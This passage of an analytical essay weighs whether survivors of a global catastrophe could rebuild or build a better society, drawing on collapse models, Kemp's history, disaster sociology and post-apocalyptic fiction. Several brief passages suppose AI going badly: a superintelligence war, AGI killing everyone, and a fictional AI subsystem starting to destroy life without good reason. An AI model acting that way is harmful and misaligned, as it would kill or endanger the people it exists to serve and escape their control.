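Arepo calls the result a number of "units of extinction". Suppose that humanity's chance of flourishing is 60 per cent today, that survivors would have a 95 per cent chance of recovery, and that a recovered civilisation would have a 40 per cent chance of flourishing. The chance of flourishing after the catastrophe is then 38 per cent. The loss is 22 percentage points out of the original 60, or about 0.37 units. Someone who considered only the 5 per cent chance that humanity would not recover might put the loss at 0.05 units.

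Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a less demanding standard for recovery in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They consider a collapse irreversible only if people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, which need not have today's institutions or technology. A world could meet this standard and still have a much smaller chance of reaching the stars, a loss that Arepo's measure would count.

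Arepo expects a second civilisation to do worse mainly because the first will have used up the most accessible resources. In the parable in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, people get all their food from a very tall apple tree and build ever longer ladders as they strip the lower branches. If they lose their ladders, their descendants must start again with short ones, under branches that are already bare. Arepo conceded a reader's objection in the comments that people who had rebuilt the long ladders would be no worse off than before, so the parable is about recovery rather than what follows it.

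The model in the essay doesn't have this problem. Suppose the time of perils lasts *N* years, with a constant probability *r* of collapse each year. A civilisation survives it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. If scarcer resources slow progress by a factor *f*, which Arepo calls *friction*, the second civilisation's time of perils lasts *fN* years, the third's *f*²*N* years, and so on.

In Arepo's most optimistic case, the time of perils lasts 120 years and the risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity survived the 80 years from 1945 to 2025, so its chance of surviving the remaining 40 is 96 per cent. The table applies the model to the second civilisation, assuming that it recovers. Arepo counts only that civilisation's own chance of success. The last column adds the chances of all later civilisations, assuming that people recover from every collapse.

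| Friction | Second civilisation's chance | Loss in units of extinction | Loss if later attempts count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 84% | 0.12 | less than 0.001 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Even without friction, the second civilisation has a lower chance of surviving than today's, because it must get through all 120 years and not just the last 40. This is the simplest form of Sisyphus risk. With an annual risk of 0.3 per cent and a friction of 4, the loss from a collapse rises to about 0.7 units.

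Counting later attempts makes little difference when friction is high, because each new civilisation faces a far longer time of perils than the last. When friction is low, later attempts make up for nearly all of the loss, but only if people always recover. If every collapse, including the first, had a 10 per cent chance of being final, the loss at a friction of 1.4 would go back up to about 0.11. So the usual question of whether people would recover remains important, and friction matters at least as much. Arepo admits that friction is extremely hard to estimate, even to within a factor of ten.

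These calculations simplify an earlier set of models in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, which Arepo published in 2022. Those models divide the future into seven states: extinction, a struggle for survival, preindustrial society, industrial society, the time of perils, settlement of several planets, and settlement of several star systems. Each state has a probability of leading to each of the others. These probabilities are constant in the simplest version but change each time civilisation collapses in the "decay" version. If resources are the main constraint, the decay version implies that a nuclear war, which destroys useful materials, is worse in the long run than a pandemic that leaves them intact.

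The most detailed version also counts small setbacks. If the risk of collapse is 0.2 per cent a year, an economic depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the overall risk of collapse. If a collapse would reduce the chance of flourishing by a fifth, the depression reduces it by about 0.4 per cent. In *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, Arepo (2023) later removed the struggle for survival from the simplest version, because people would almost certainly get through it. Arepo also separated today's time of perils from any later one.

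In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated repeated collapse in ten imagined civilisations over a thousand years. Each civilisation uses its resources at a steady rate and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period, it restarts with a fraction of its original stock. One authoritarian civilisation begins with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year, so without disasters it lasts about 333 years. It is then dormant for 40 years and restarts with 60 units, enough for only 50 more years.

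Across Blanco and colleagues' ten simulated scenarios, civilisation was active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. This share depended most on the rate of depletion and the fraction of resources that returned after a collapse. But the researchers chose these values to fit their scenarios, without observations to base them on. Every collapse in the simulation also ends in a restart, so it cannot show how likely a permanent collapse is.

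Arepo's measure treats quality of life as constant, which seriously limits its use as a guide to whether survivors could build a good future. It counts a cruel empire spread across a thousand stars as flourishing, but not a happy civilisation that never leaves Earth. The 2022 models also leave out any change in values after a catastrophe and include little about AI. Arepo suspects life would be worse after a collapse, which would make the loss larger.

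Arepo also accepts that the argument would be irrelevant if AGI arrived within about a decade, killed everyone if it went wrong, and solved all other problems if it went well. Someone who expects AGI very soon might still reject either of the other two assumptions, because AGI might trigger a nuclear war that some people survive, or go well but leave many of today's dangers in place.

### Whether modern progress is worth protecting

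All of this assumes that the progress of recent centuries was good. Beckstead had heard people argue that it was harmful on balance, because it damaged the environment, promoted inequality, changed how humans treat animals and destroyed traditional cultures. If so, a catastrophe that interrupted it might be good.

Beckstead replies that modern progress has brought problems but has clearly been good on balance, and that people could correct many of the problems with far less harm than hundreds of millions of deaths. He also doubts that a catastrophe would do enough good as a warning shot to make up for the harm. He admits that he has not fully explained these judgements and would find them hard to justify formally.

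The claim about the overall balance is disputable, especially for anyone who gives much weight to animals. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. They think the suffering on factory farms plausibly outweighs everything good in the world today. This suffering wouldn't make a collapse desirable, since survivors who regained today's technology could build factory farms again.

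Beckstead's point about the loss of life doesn't depend on the overall balance. Someone who thinks modern society is deeply unjust still has better ways to change it than letting hundreds of millions of people die. This is a reason to prevent a catastrophe, but it has no bearing on what the survivors could do if one happened anyway. They might be able to build a better society than the one they lost.

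## The view that collapse can make room for a better society

The best-known stories of a better world after a catastrophe are religious. In the Book of Genesis, God sees that people have filled the earth with violence, drowns everyone except Noah's family of eight, and lets them begin again. In the older Babylonian poem *Atrahasis*, the gods send a flood because people have become so numerous and noisy that the chief god cannot sleep. Afterward, the gods limit the population through infertility, infant deaths and orders of priestesses who may not have children.

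The Book of Revelation, the last in the Christian Bible, puts the destruction in the future. Plagues and wars kill much of humanity, and a rich city called Babylon, which most scholars take to stand for Rome, burns. Merchants weep because nobody will now buy their cargoes, which include slaves, while a voice calls on the saints to rejoice. After a last judgement come "a new heaven and a new earth", where nobody dies or mourns.

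In Genesis, God chooses the survivors of the flood for their goodness, but remarks straight afterward that the human heart is still evil from youth. Noah soon gets drunk and condemns a grandson to slavery. In Revelation, God prevents a relapse by shutting out the wicked and abolishing death. Anyone who hopes for a better society after a catastrophe without divine intervention needs another reason to think the survivors would do better than their ancestors. The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp argues that collapse has often freed people from rulers who exploited them. The essayist Rebecca Solnit argues that disasters bring out a generosity that ordinary life suppresses.

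### Kemp's Goliaths

In *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse, Kemp (2025) avoids the word "civilisation" because he sees nothing civil about slavery or human sacrifice. He uses the term *Goliath* instead, meaning a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. A Goliath is broader than a state: Rome's included the empire, the power of masters over slaves and the power of men over women. Kemp chose the name because these societies, like the Bronze Age giant whom David kills with a single stone, are large, violent and often surprisingly fragile.

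Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* summarises three conditions that Kemp thinks allow Goliaths to grow. People depend on resources that are easy to see, steal and store, such as grain. A few people can monopolise the best weapons. And the land is "caged", meaning that people who dislike their rulers cannot easily leave. Inequality then increases, rivals fight over status and spoils, and eventually a drought or a revolt brings down a society that might once have survived it. In Kemp's dataset of more than 300 states over 5,000 years, the average state lasted 326 years, and the average empire of over a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years.

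Most surviving descriptions of these collapses come from the people who lost most, or from scribes they paid. An inscription in a governor's tomb from the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, about 4,000 years ago, claims that starving people ate their own children. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and conflict but little evidence of mass death, and ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a collection of poems about the period, complains at length that the poor now own beds and tombs.

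### Taller bodies and poorer houses

Since peasants left few written records, Kemp relies heavily on their skeletons. In *The rewards of ruin*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he reports that people in Italy were growing taller before Rome's rise. Under the empire this growth slowed so much that they ended up 8 cm shorter than they would have been had the earlier trend continued. After the western empire fell, skeletons across continental Europe became taller, with less tooth decay and fewer marks of injury and infection.

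He gives several explanations. Tax collectors no longer took people's grain. Farmers who did not have to grow crops for tax could eat more animal protein. People left the cities, where infections spread easily. Where many had died or moved away, the remaining workers could bargain for better wages.

The 8 cm is the gap between actual heights and an extrapolated trend, not a measured fall in height. A larger study, *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019), supports the general pattern but casts doubt on part of Kemp's explanation. It combines more than 35,000 bone measurements from over 10,000 adults born between 500 BC and AD 750. Its index of physical well-being fell during the last two centuries BC and was lowest in the late first century AD. The index then rose slowly, and much faster from the fifth century, when the western empire fell.

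The recovery therefore began more than three centuries before the fall, while Rome was near the height of its power. Other measures moved in the opposite direction. Animal bones indicate that people ate the most meat at the empire's peak. They also ate a wider range of fruit and vegetables then, and lived in better houses than before or afterwards. In Egypt, family incomes rose from about two to about four times the subsistence level before a great epidemic in AD 165, and then declined.

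Jongman and colleagues think disease is the most likely explanation. Rome's roads and shipping connected large, dirty cities, so infections spread easily between them. When the cities shrank, people's physical health improved even though they had less to eat and less comfortable homes. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may be biased, because many Romans of the earlier period, perhaps especially the wealthier ones, were cremated and left no skeletons to measure.

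If disease was the main cause, the Roman case offers little reassurance about the collapse of a modern society. Sewers, vaccines and antibiotics have already removed most of the health risk of living in cities. People who lost these protections would live farther apart but would also die of infections that doctors can now cure.

Height is an unreliable measure of living conditions. Women became shorter after the Black Death, and Kemp thinks this probably reflects better conditions, because well-fed girls start menstruating earlier and so stop growing sooner. He also treats the faster growth in women's heights after the Bronze Age empires fell as a sign of better conditions. He may be right both times, but if so, we can't tell from height alone whether life improved.

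Kemp's main modern example is Somalia, where the dictatorship of Mohamed Siad Barre fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia improved less on most measures, so regional progress cannot explain all of Somalia's improvement. School enrolment and adult literacy fell, which Kemp blames mainly on donors withdrawing their aid.

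This is better evidence than the bones, because it covers many aspects of life and includes a comparison. But the rest of the world was intact when Somalia collapsed, so Somalis could import medicines and receive money from relatives abroad, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

### What fills the gap

Even where a collapse helped ordinary people, the benefit often ended when new rulers arrived. Kemp attributes most of the violence after a collapse to small groups of armed men trying to build the next empire. To keep the benefit, survivors would need to outlive the old regime and stop such groups from replacing it.

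How easily survivors could move away from a would-be king would depend partly on how many of them there were. The imaginary war over superintelligence left about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in 1750, when kings and emperors taxed a large share of the world's farmers. The survivors would depend on grain, and some would have guns. If only eight million people were left, as in MacAskill's example, they could move away much more easily.

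In *Remember David*, a mostly sympathetic review, Smaje (2026), who writes about small-scale farming, gives population even more importance. He doubts that states arose mainly because grain is easy to tax, since rulers have managed for millennia by taxing land and people. He thinks it matters more that grain can feed many people in a small area. If he is right, a thinly spread population might stay free for generations, but growing enough to rebuild industry would also make it easier to rule.

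### Why Kemp fears the next collapse

Kemp doesn't want anyone to bring about a collapse. In an essay quoted in *Civilisational collapse has a bright past*, a 2019 notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he called collapse a "double-edged sword" that in the modern world might have "only a dark future". He argued that the outcome depends partly on how easily and safely people can return to other ways of living.

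Surviving the collapse of a city or empire used to be fairly easy. About 90 per cent of people in the Roman Empire lived in the countryside, and a Spanish peasant might barely have noticed its fall. At Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi where priests practised human sacrifice, half the population left within fifty years. They had somewhere to go and knew how to feed themselves.

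More than half of humanity now lives in cities, and states claim almost all habitable land. The average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, including food, heating and electricity, compared with about 4,000 for a hunter-gatherer in ice-age Europe. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and farmers grow much of this with fertiliser made from fossil fuels. Wismayer reports that Kemp calls this situation a "rungless ladder", on which the higher people climb, the farther they fall.

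Many modern states are also worth keeping. Kemp proposes a "Somalia-Denmark rule", under which a collapse does more harm the more helpful the state was and the more its citizens relied on it. Few Danes, for example, would gain from losing their hospitals and pensions. Modern states also have weapons that Rome did not, including around 10,000 nuclear warheads in stockpiles.

Earlier collapses were also local. Byron Gray, who teaches Kemp's book, says in Stanford's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* that a crisis in North America once could not reach Europe. Smaje agrees with Kemp that single societies now collapse less often but that the danger of a general collapse is growing. In its summary of *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Penguin predicts that such a collapse would probably be "global, swift and irreversible".

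Kemp would rather get the benefits of a collapse without having one, much as Beckstead proposed less deadly remedies for complaints about modern life. He suggests letting juries of randomly chosen citizens decide on dangerous technologies and capping personal wealth at $10 million. His history is therefore a poor argument for welcoming a catastrophe, though it is a better one against assuming that people need a strong ruler to live decently afterwards.

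### Mutual aid after disasters

Many people assume that life without government would be a war of all against all. The best-known defender of this view is the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, though Kemp finds much the same idea in ancient Hindu and Buddhist scriptures. Disaster films usually reflect it too, with crowds trampling and robbing one another as soon as the police disappear.

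Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009) describes how people acted in five real disasters: the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, the Halifax explosion of 1917, the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. In San Francisco, a woman named Anna Holshouser started a soup kitchen in a park with one tin can to drink from and one pie plate to eat from. It was soon feeding two or three hundred people a day. Many survivors of such disasters later remembered them almost happily, because they had been useful and had felt close to their neighbours.

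Officials often behaved worse than the public. San Francisco's mayor authorised troops and police to shoot looters. In New Orleans after Katrina, police officers shot unarmed people on a bridge, killing two. Solnit said in an interview, Karlin's *Rebecca Solnit on how disasters can move us*, that the authorities had "believed every standard lie about disaster and human nature". She calls this kind of reaction "elite panic", a term coined by two researchers at Rutgers University. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s notice of *A Paradise Built in Hell* highlights her claim that such overreaction often threatens survivors more than looting does.

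Sociologists already knew much of this, as the National Book Critics Circle (2009) noted. Samuel Prince, a clergyman in Halifax, wrote the first major study after a munitions ship blew up in the harbour and killed nearly 2,000 people. He described strangers sharing food and shelter, and followed the city's recovery over the next couple of years. Prince concluded that catastrophe always brings social change but not always progress.

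Starting in 1950, Charles Fritz and colleagues at the University of Chicago sent interviewers to the sites of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes. Fritz argued that a disaster gives people an urgent common task and lets them share their suffering openly, so differences of rank matter less for a while. Enrico Quarantelli, who had worked on the Chicago project, co-founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963. Its teams studied hundreds of disasters, usually arriving within days to interview officials and residents. They rarely found mass panic, and they found that people who happened to be nearby carried out most rescues.

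These studies are good evidence about the first days and weeks, and they count heavily against the idea that survivors would immediately turn on one another. They are much weaker evidence about the following decades. People in the disasters that Fritz and Quarantelli studied could usually expect the danger to pass and help to arrive. A relief train from Boston reached Halifax two days after the explosion. After the imaginary war, no intact city could send help, and the harvests would fail for several years.

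Kemp's evolutionary argument has the same problem. He thinks generosity in a crisis helped our ancestors survive, and gives the example of the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in southern Africa who exchange gifts with partners up to 200 kilometres away. When food runs out in one place, people can stay with a partner in another. This works very well in a local drought, but it would be almost useless in a nuclear winter because the partner would be starving too.

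Evidence from longer and more complete disasters is less encouraging. In 1972, a dam holding coal waste burst above Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing 125 people and leaving about four-fifths of the valley's residents homeless. The sociologist Kai Erikson interviewed survivors over the next two years and found none of the fellow feeling that earlier researchers had described. People were withdrawn and demoralised, partly because the flood had destroyed the community that might have supported them, and the authorities had scattered neighbours among different trailer camps. In a 1980 review of famine studies, the anthropologist Robert Dirks found that people often share more when food first becomes scarce. As hunger continues, they stop helping friends and distant relatives, and eventually members of the same household may compete for food.

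Some mutual aid does lead to lasting institutions. After the Mexico City earthquake, seamstresses founded a union because their employers had rescued machinery before workers, and tenants' groups pressed the government into rebuilding tens of thousands of homes. But the tenants could do this only because there was still a government to press. Solnit herself thinks only that a disaster shows people what they are capable of, and that they then have to turn this into something durable.

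### How novelists imagine it

Novelists can follow survivors for much longer than sociologists have. In Carrie Vaughn's *Bannerless* (2017), epidemics, storms and economic collapse have destroyed most of the United States, but decades later, farming communities along the Pacific coast are doing fairly well. People live in households and share the work. A household that proves it can support a child earns a banner, which allows it to have one. Everyone else must use contraception. The main character, Enid, investigates breaches of the rules, including a suspicious death in a village where people have things to hide.

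Vaughn's communities are peaceful and fairly equal because they keep their numbers within what the land can feed. The gods of *Atrahasis* also limited the population after their flood, but Vaughn's communities do it without killing babies. Their system still gives officials power over people's bodies, and a household that loses its chance of a banner has no real alternative. A reader from a rich modern country may find this oppressive, while someone whose parents lived through the famine might think it a small sacrifice. The novel makes it plausible that a decent society could survive with little technology, but it also shows that scarcity would limit people's freedom even under well-meaning rulers.

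Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower* (1993) takes place during the collapse. Lauren Olamina, a teenager in a walled neighbourhood near Los Angeles, invents a religion called Earthseed, whose central belief is that God is change. After raiders burn the neighbourhood, she walks north and gathers companions, including people who have escaped debt slavery. They take turns on guard, teach one another to read and found a settlement called Acorn.

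Butler's Lauren cannot rely on a natural disposition towards utopia. She has to kill on the road, and people come to trust one another slowly, by keeping watch while others sleep. In the sequel, *Parable of the Talents* (1998), a Christian militia captures Acorn, enslaves its adults and takes away their children. Although its members treat one another well, the settlement fails because its neighbours are stronger. Earthseed survives as a movement and eventually sends people into space.

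The characters in Cory Doctorow's *Walkaway* (2017) leave a society dominated by the super-rich and settle in places that industry has ruined and abandoned. They use fabrication machines to turn scrap into whatever they need. When newcomers take over a communal inn in order to rank its members by merit, its leading builder, Limpopo, leaves rather than fight for it, and her group builds another inn.

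Doctorow has named Solnit's book as an influence. In an essay for *Wired* the same year, he argued that utopia and dystopia differ more in what happens when everything fails than in how well everything runs. By this definition, a society of hungry people who share their food could be a utopia. The definition usefully corrects pictures of utopia as a place without problems, but it describes how people respond to trouble and leaves out how much trouble they have, even if they live through forty years of famine.

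Limpopo's strategy also depends on the machines. In Kemp's terms, the walkaways live on uncaged land, and they own little worth stealing because the machines let them replace what they lose. A farmer who abandons a field just before the harvest, by contrast, may starve.

### The right survivors

A sceptic may say that these communities succeed because their authors chose who would live in them. Lauren picks her companions, and Doctorow's walkaways are volunteers who already dislike hierarchy. Who survived a nuclear war would depend mainly on where people happened to be.

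The best reply comes from the disaster studies, because nobody chose those survivors either. The people who dug out their neighbours in Mexico City just happened to live there. *Bannerless* also doesn't require everyone to be good. Enid's job is to catch people who cheat, and the communities survive because they catch enough of them.

This reply is convincing about most people, but a few could still ruin a settlement. Kemp thinks that only a small minority, mostly men, seek status by dominating others. If one person in a hundred were ready to take power by force, a valley of a thousand people would contain ten of them, and the other 990 would have to act together to stop them. Foragers have done this, as when the men of a Ju/'hoansi group shot a man named /Twa with poisoned arrows after he had killed three people. Stopping ten men who controlled the only working rifles would be harder.

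Kemp may also underestimate the problem. He writes that people "need to be programmed to commit murder". In *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the economist Paul Seabright replies that this ignores a vast amount of research and is hard to reconcile with the enthusiastic violence in Kemp's own history. Seabright doubts that oppressors who built states by force did so with great reluctance.

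### The people the averages leave out

Descriptions of life after a collapse cover only the survivors. If hunger kills the weakest first, the average survivor will be healthier than the average person was before, even if nobody's health has improved. Somalia's statistics from a decade after Barre fell do not include the people, probably more than 200,000, who died in the famine of 1992.

For ancient collapses, Kemp reasonably answers that many of the missing people had moved. Syria's civil war killed around 656,500 people but displaced about 14 million. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000 partly because people left after the free grain stopped. But in a near-extinction, most of the missing people would, by definition, be dead.

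Suppose 7.2 billion people die in the imaginary war and each loses 40 years of life, a total of 288 billion years. Suppose also that the 800 million survivors build a society in which every year of life is a tenth better than before. The improvement adds the equivalent of 80 million years of life annually, so at that population it would take 3,600 years to match what the dead lost. If the children the dead would have had also count, the smaller world falls further behind every year until its population has largely recovered.

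Defenders of the view can reply that they never claimed a better society would make up for the catastrophe. Once it has happened, survivors cannot bring anyone back, but whether they can live well is still worth asking. Kemp and Solnit both take this approach, since neither recommends a disaster. Their evidence gives survivors some grounds for hope, but it cannot justify the deaths of billions.

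## Fiction about survivors who repeat the mistake or live under machines

Vaughn, Octavia Butler and Doctorow wrote about people who build something better than what collapsed. Other writers have been less hopeful. Their characters fight the same war again, outlaw the machines they fear or let a machine guide them. In one recent novel, an AI writes the life story of the last human. Each plot depends on assumptions about what people would keep, what they would lose and who would decide, so we can read these stories as arguments and ask whether they are good ones.

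### The second nuclear war in *A Canticle for Leibowitz*

Walter M. Miller Jr.'s *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) begins about six centuries after a nuclear war called the Flame Deluge. Survivors of the war blamed the educated. Mobs killed scientists and eventually anyone who could read, and burned the books they found. Isaac Leibowitz, an electrical engineer who had worked for the US military, took refuge in a monastery and founded an order of monks to hide, memorise and copy what was left. A technician betrayed him to the mob, but his order survived.

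By the twenty-sixth century, the monks no longer understand most of their archive. A novice called Francis finds a fallout shelter with a sign giving its capacity as fifteen, and concludes that fifteen Fallouts once lived there. He believes a Fallout is a monster, half salamander and half incubus. He finds an electrical blueprint among the papers inside and spends fifteen years making a copy decorated with gold, without knowing what the blueprint is for.

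In 3174, a scholar named Thon Taddeo visits the abbey and finds that a monk has built an electric lamp powered by a treadmill. Taddeo works under the protection of his cousin Hannegan, who rules Texarkana and is conquering his neighbours. By 3781, people have starships and nuclear weapons. Two superpowers go to war after fifty years of hostility, and a small party of monks leaves for a colony near another star. They go to preserve human civilisation as well as the Church, according to New Oxford Review's *The Burden of History & the Promise of Divine Life*, but the archive they take includes the science that made the bombs possible.

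Critics disagree about what causes the second war, and one possible cause is scientific knowledge. *Memory in the Apocalyptic Archive* (Blackwell, 2019) quotes Niall Slater and Jerry Jacobs, who thought that the novel "demonized" the search for it. The mobs took much the same view and acted on it about as thoroughly as anyone could, yet they only delayed the war. Burning the archive might not have delayed it much longer, because Taddeo had already worked out much of the science independently. He estimates that the monk's lamp skips about twenty years of experiments, a short time in a story that covers eighteen centuries.

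Miller's other fiction also counts against this reading. He was an engineer as well as a Catholic, and Samuelson (1976), in *The Lost Canticles of Walter M. Miller, Jr*, calls him an "unashamed technophile". Samuelson found no hint in Miller's stories about collapse that technological progress was to blame, only "some shadowy kind of mismanagement". In "It Takes a Thief" (1952), the danger comes from forgetting. The descendants of colonists on Mars have divided their ancestors' knowledge into ritual sayings, each belonging to one person. A young man steals enough of them to realise that his people have twelve Martian years to regain control of the machinery that keeps them alive.

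Blackwell blames institutions, and thinks the moral failure in *Canticle* is the scientists' "willful ignorance" of what the government wants. Taddeo knows what kind of ruler his cousin Hannegan is, but accepts his wars because Hannegan lets him do his research. Blackwell compares this with the United States in 1953, when the government paid for more than half of all scientific research. The abbot refuses to send the archive to Texarkana but allows Taddeo to study it, and after that the abbey can't control how anyone uses it. When Hannegan makes loyalty to the Pope punishable by death, the Church excommunicates him.

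Miller had some experience of how governments use science. In February 1944, he served in one of the bomber crews that destroyed the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy. The raid killed 230 civilians and, in Blackwell's account, helped the Germans more than the Allies.

Others find the cause in human nature. Chopra (2014), in *Mankind as Deluded Sisyphus*, starts from a passage in which Joshua, the monk who leads the escape, reflects that people grew more miserable as they came closer to creating paradise. Chopra takes this to mean that people enjoy striving for a better world more than living in one, so they destroy what they have built in order to begin again. If this were true, recovery would be pointless, and so would the monks' escape, because the colonists would eventually wreck their new world too.

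But the plot doesn't require so sweeping an explanation, because a few officials in two governments start the war, and most of the people it kills had no say in it. With a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the two superpowers would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one war over their fifty years of hostility, even if nobody wanted to return to darkness. Blackwell's explanation therefore seems better than Chopra's, although institutions consist of people, and Miller may have thought that no institution could make them safe. Near the end, he offers a Catholic remedy that nobody could adopt as a policy, in which a woman's second head, asleep all her life, wakes up apparently free of original sin.

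The monks also preserve some kinds of knowledge much better than others. A blueprint is still usable after twelve hundred years if somebody can read it. The abbey's account of the war has turned into a legend written in the style of the Bible, and Taddeo doubts that it is true. He prefers the theory that an older race manufactured the people of his time. Brians (2016) explains in *Walter M. Miller, Jr.: A Canticle for Leibowitz*, a guide for students, that Taddeo has mistaken a fragment of Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", for history. The abbot suspects that Taddeo likes the theory because it excuses him from learning from his ancestors' mistakes. So survivors could recover all their ancestors' knowledge of physics and still not believe the warnings about how to use it.

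### Banning thinking machines in *Erewhon* and *Dune*

If survivors can't trust their institutions or their own natures with a technology, they might try to outlaw it for good. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that does this. The narrator crosses a mountain range in a distant colony and reaches the country, where officials imprison him for carrying a watch. Centuries earlier, its machines were more advanced than Victorian England's. Then a professor wrote a book predicting that machines would one day replace humanity, and he persuaded the country to destroy most of them.

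Butler recalled in a preface that the part of the novel he wrote first was an article called "Darwin among the Machines", which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The professor in the novel applies evolution to engines. He concedes that machines have little or no consciousness, but points out that a mollusc does not have much either, and that machines have improved far faster than animals ever did. He fears the speed of this change rather than any existing machine, so he wants people to destroy the most advanced machines while they still can, even though those machines are harmless.

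Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, so a spade extends the arm and people who give up their machines cripple themselves. The professor wins, but his side then has to decide which machines to ban. After years of argument, they agree to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, which is just far enough back to include a kind of mangle, or laundry press, that washerwomen use and the authorities have declared dangerous. The civil war between supporters and opponents of machines is said to have halved the population. Butler treats much of this as comedy, but the difficulty is real. A rule against dangerous machines needs a definition of "dangerous", and people who would lose their livelihoods under one definition have good reason to fight for another.

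In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a similar ban has lasted for more than ten thousand years. It came from a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name many readers take as a tribute to Samuel Butler. Its chief commandment is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert says little about the revolt, but an old woman from a powerful religious sisterhood explains its cause to the young hero, Paul Atreides. People handed their thinking over to machines because they hoped to be free, and other people who had machines enslaved them. Her complaint is about human masters, so it is closer to MacAskill's dictator with an obedient army of robots than to Butler's evolving engines.

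In *Dune*, humanity has settled thousands of planets without computers and lives under a feudal government, in which an emperor shares power with noble families who own whole worlds. Human specialists do the work that computers might have done. *Mentats* train from childhood to calculate and analyse for the lords who employ them. The navigators of the Spacing Guild, which controls all travel between the stars, find safe routes by taking spice, a drug that lets them see a little of the future. Spice comes from only one planet, so whoever holds it has enormous power.

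Herbert doesn't show that the ban caused the feudalism, though it plausibly could have. Anyone can easily copy a computer program, but a Mentat takes years to train and serves one master. If all expert thinking has to come from rare people, whoever controls their training and employment can keep the benefits. But the monopoly on spice might have produced an aristocracy anyway, and countries have been democratic without computers. New Zealand, where Butler had his idea, gave women the vote in 1893.

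The ban seems to work in that no machine rules anyone in the novel, but it does much less to protect people from a human mind that others cannot match. Paul becomes far better at seeing the future than any navigator, and his followers worship him. In the sequel, *Dune Messiah* (1969), he estimates that the holy war fought in his name has killed sixty-one billion people.

### Machines that guide or replace a lost civilisation

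In David Brin's *The Postman* (1985), nuclear explosions, germ weapons and years of attacks by survivalist militias have destroyed the United States. A wandering actor named Gordon Krantz finds a dead postman's uniform and puts it on to keep warm. To get food and shelter, he claims to represent a "Restored United States". Villagers believe him because they badly want to, and they start writing letters to one another.

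In Corvallis, Oregon, Gordon finds a prosperous community that follows the advice of Cyclops, an intelligent computer that survived the war. People from the surrounding country trade food for its advice and predictions. Gordon eventually learns that a mob wrecked Cyclops years ago. Scientists have kept up the pretence that it works because they think the belief preserves hope, order and what remains of scientific knowledge. Gordon can't fairly condemn them, since the government he claims to represent does not exist either, and he joins them against the militias.

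Brin makes a good case for the lie. The letters do connect the villages, and the advice comes from educated people who mean well. But the farmers pay for the advice without knowing who gives it, so they cannot dismiss the advisers. If the scientists died and greedier people took over, the voice of Cyclops might sound the same. People who obeyed a working superintelligence would have a similar problem, because they could not follow its reasoning well enough to tell good guidance from bad.

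The machine in the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (Guerrilla Games, 2017) does work. In the 2060s, a company owned by Ted Faro loses control of military robots that can copy themselves and use living things as fuel. The engineer Elisabet Sobeck works out that they will destroy all life on Earth in little more than a year, and that breaking the codes that control them will take decades. She therefore designs an AI called GAIA to outlast the catastrophe, shut the robots down, repair the air and oceans, bring back plants and animals, and grow new human beings from stored genetic material. Officials tell the public that the project is a weapon that will save everyone if people can hold the robots back long enough. Like the belief in Cyclops, this lie gives people hope, but it also leads them to die delaying the robots for a project that cannot save them.

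GAIA succeeds, but without APOLLO, the subsystem that was supposed to teach the new humans everything their predecessors had known. Faro erased it before the end and murdered the project's leaders, saying that knowledge had ruined humanity and that the new people would be better off innocent. Robots raise the first children with lessons fit only for the very young, then release them into a world they do not understand. Almost a thousand years later, their descendants live in tribes and hunt GAIA's animal-shaped machines for parts, and some of the tribes worship the ruins.

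Faro shares the view of knowledge held by the mobs in *Canticle*, and keeping people innocent works out no better than keeping them illiterate did. One king has thousands of captives killed to please the sun. HADES, another of GAIA's subsystems, is meant to destroy life on the planet if the restoration goes wrong, so that GAIA can try again. When it starts to do this without good reason, almost nobody alive knows what it is. Aloy, the heroine, has to find out from old recordings, the kind of material APOLLO would have taught everyone.

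The game is a strong argument against letting one person make an irreversible choice for everyone who comes after, especially if that person caused the disaster and would rather nobody remembered it. It is less convincing as an argument that APOLLO would have made the new world good, because the people who built Faro's robots already had all of human history to learn from.

It is also debatable whether this counts as recovery. Only a few people in hiding survive the robots, and the new humans inherit only genes and some machines from the old ones. Someone who values the continued existence of human beings might think that GAIA saved humanity, while someone who values languages, friendships and memories might think that humanity died and a different people now lives on the same planet.

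### A restored planet without people

Debbie Urbanski's *After World* (2023) has no new humans. In the novel, climate change has damaged the Earth so badly that humanity's extinction appears to be the best way to save other species, and a virus has made everyone infertile. Sen, the last human, lives near Syracuse, New York, and her job is to record what she observes as people disappear and forests return.

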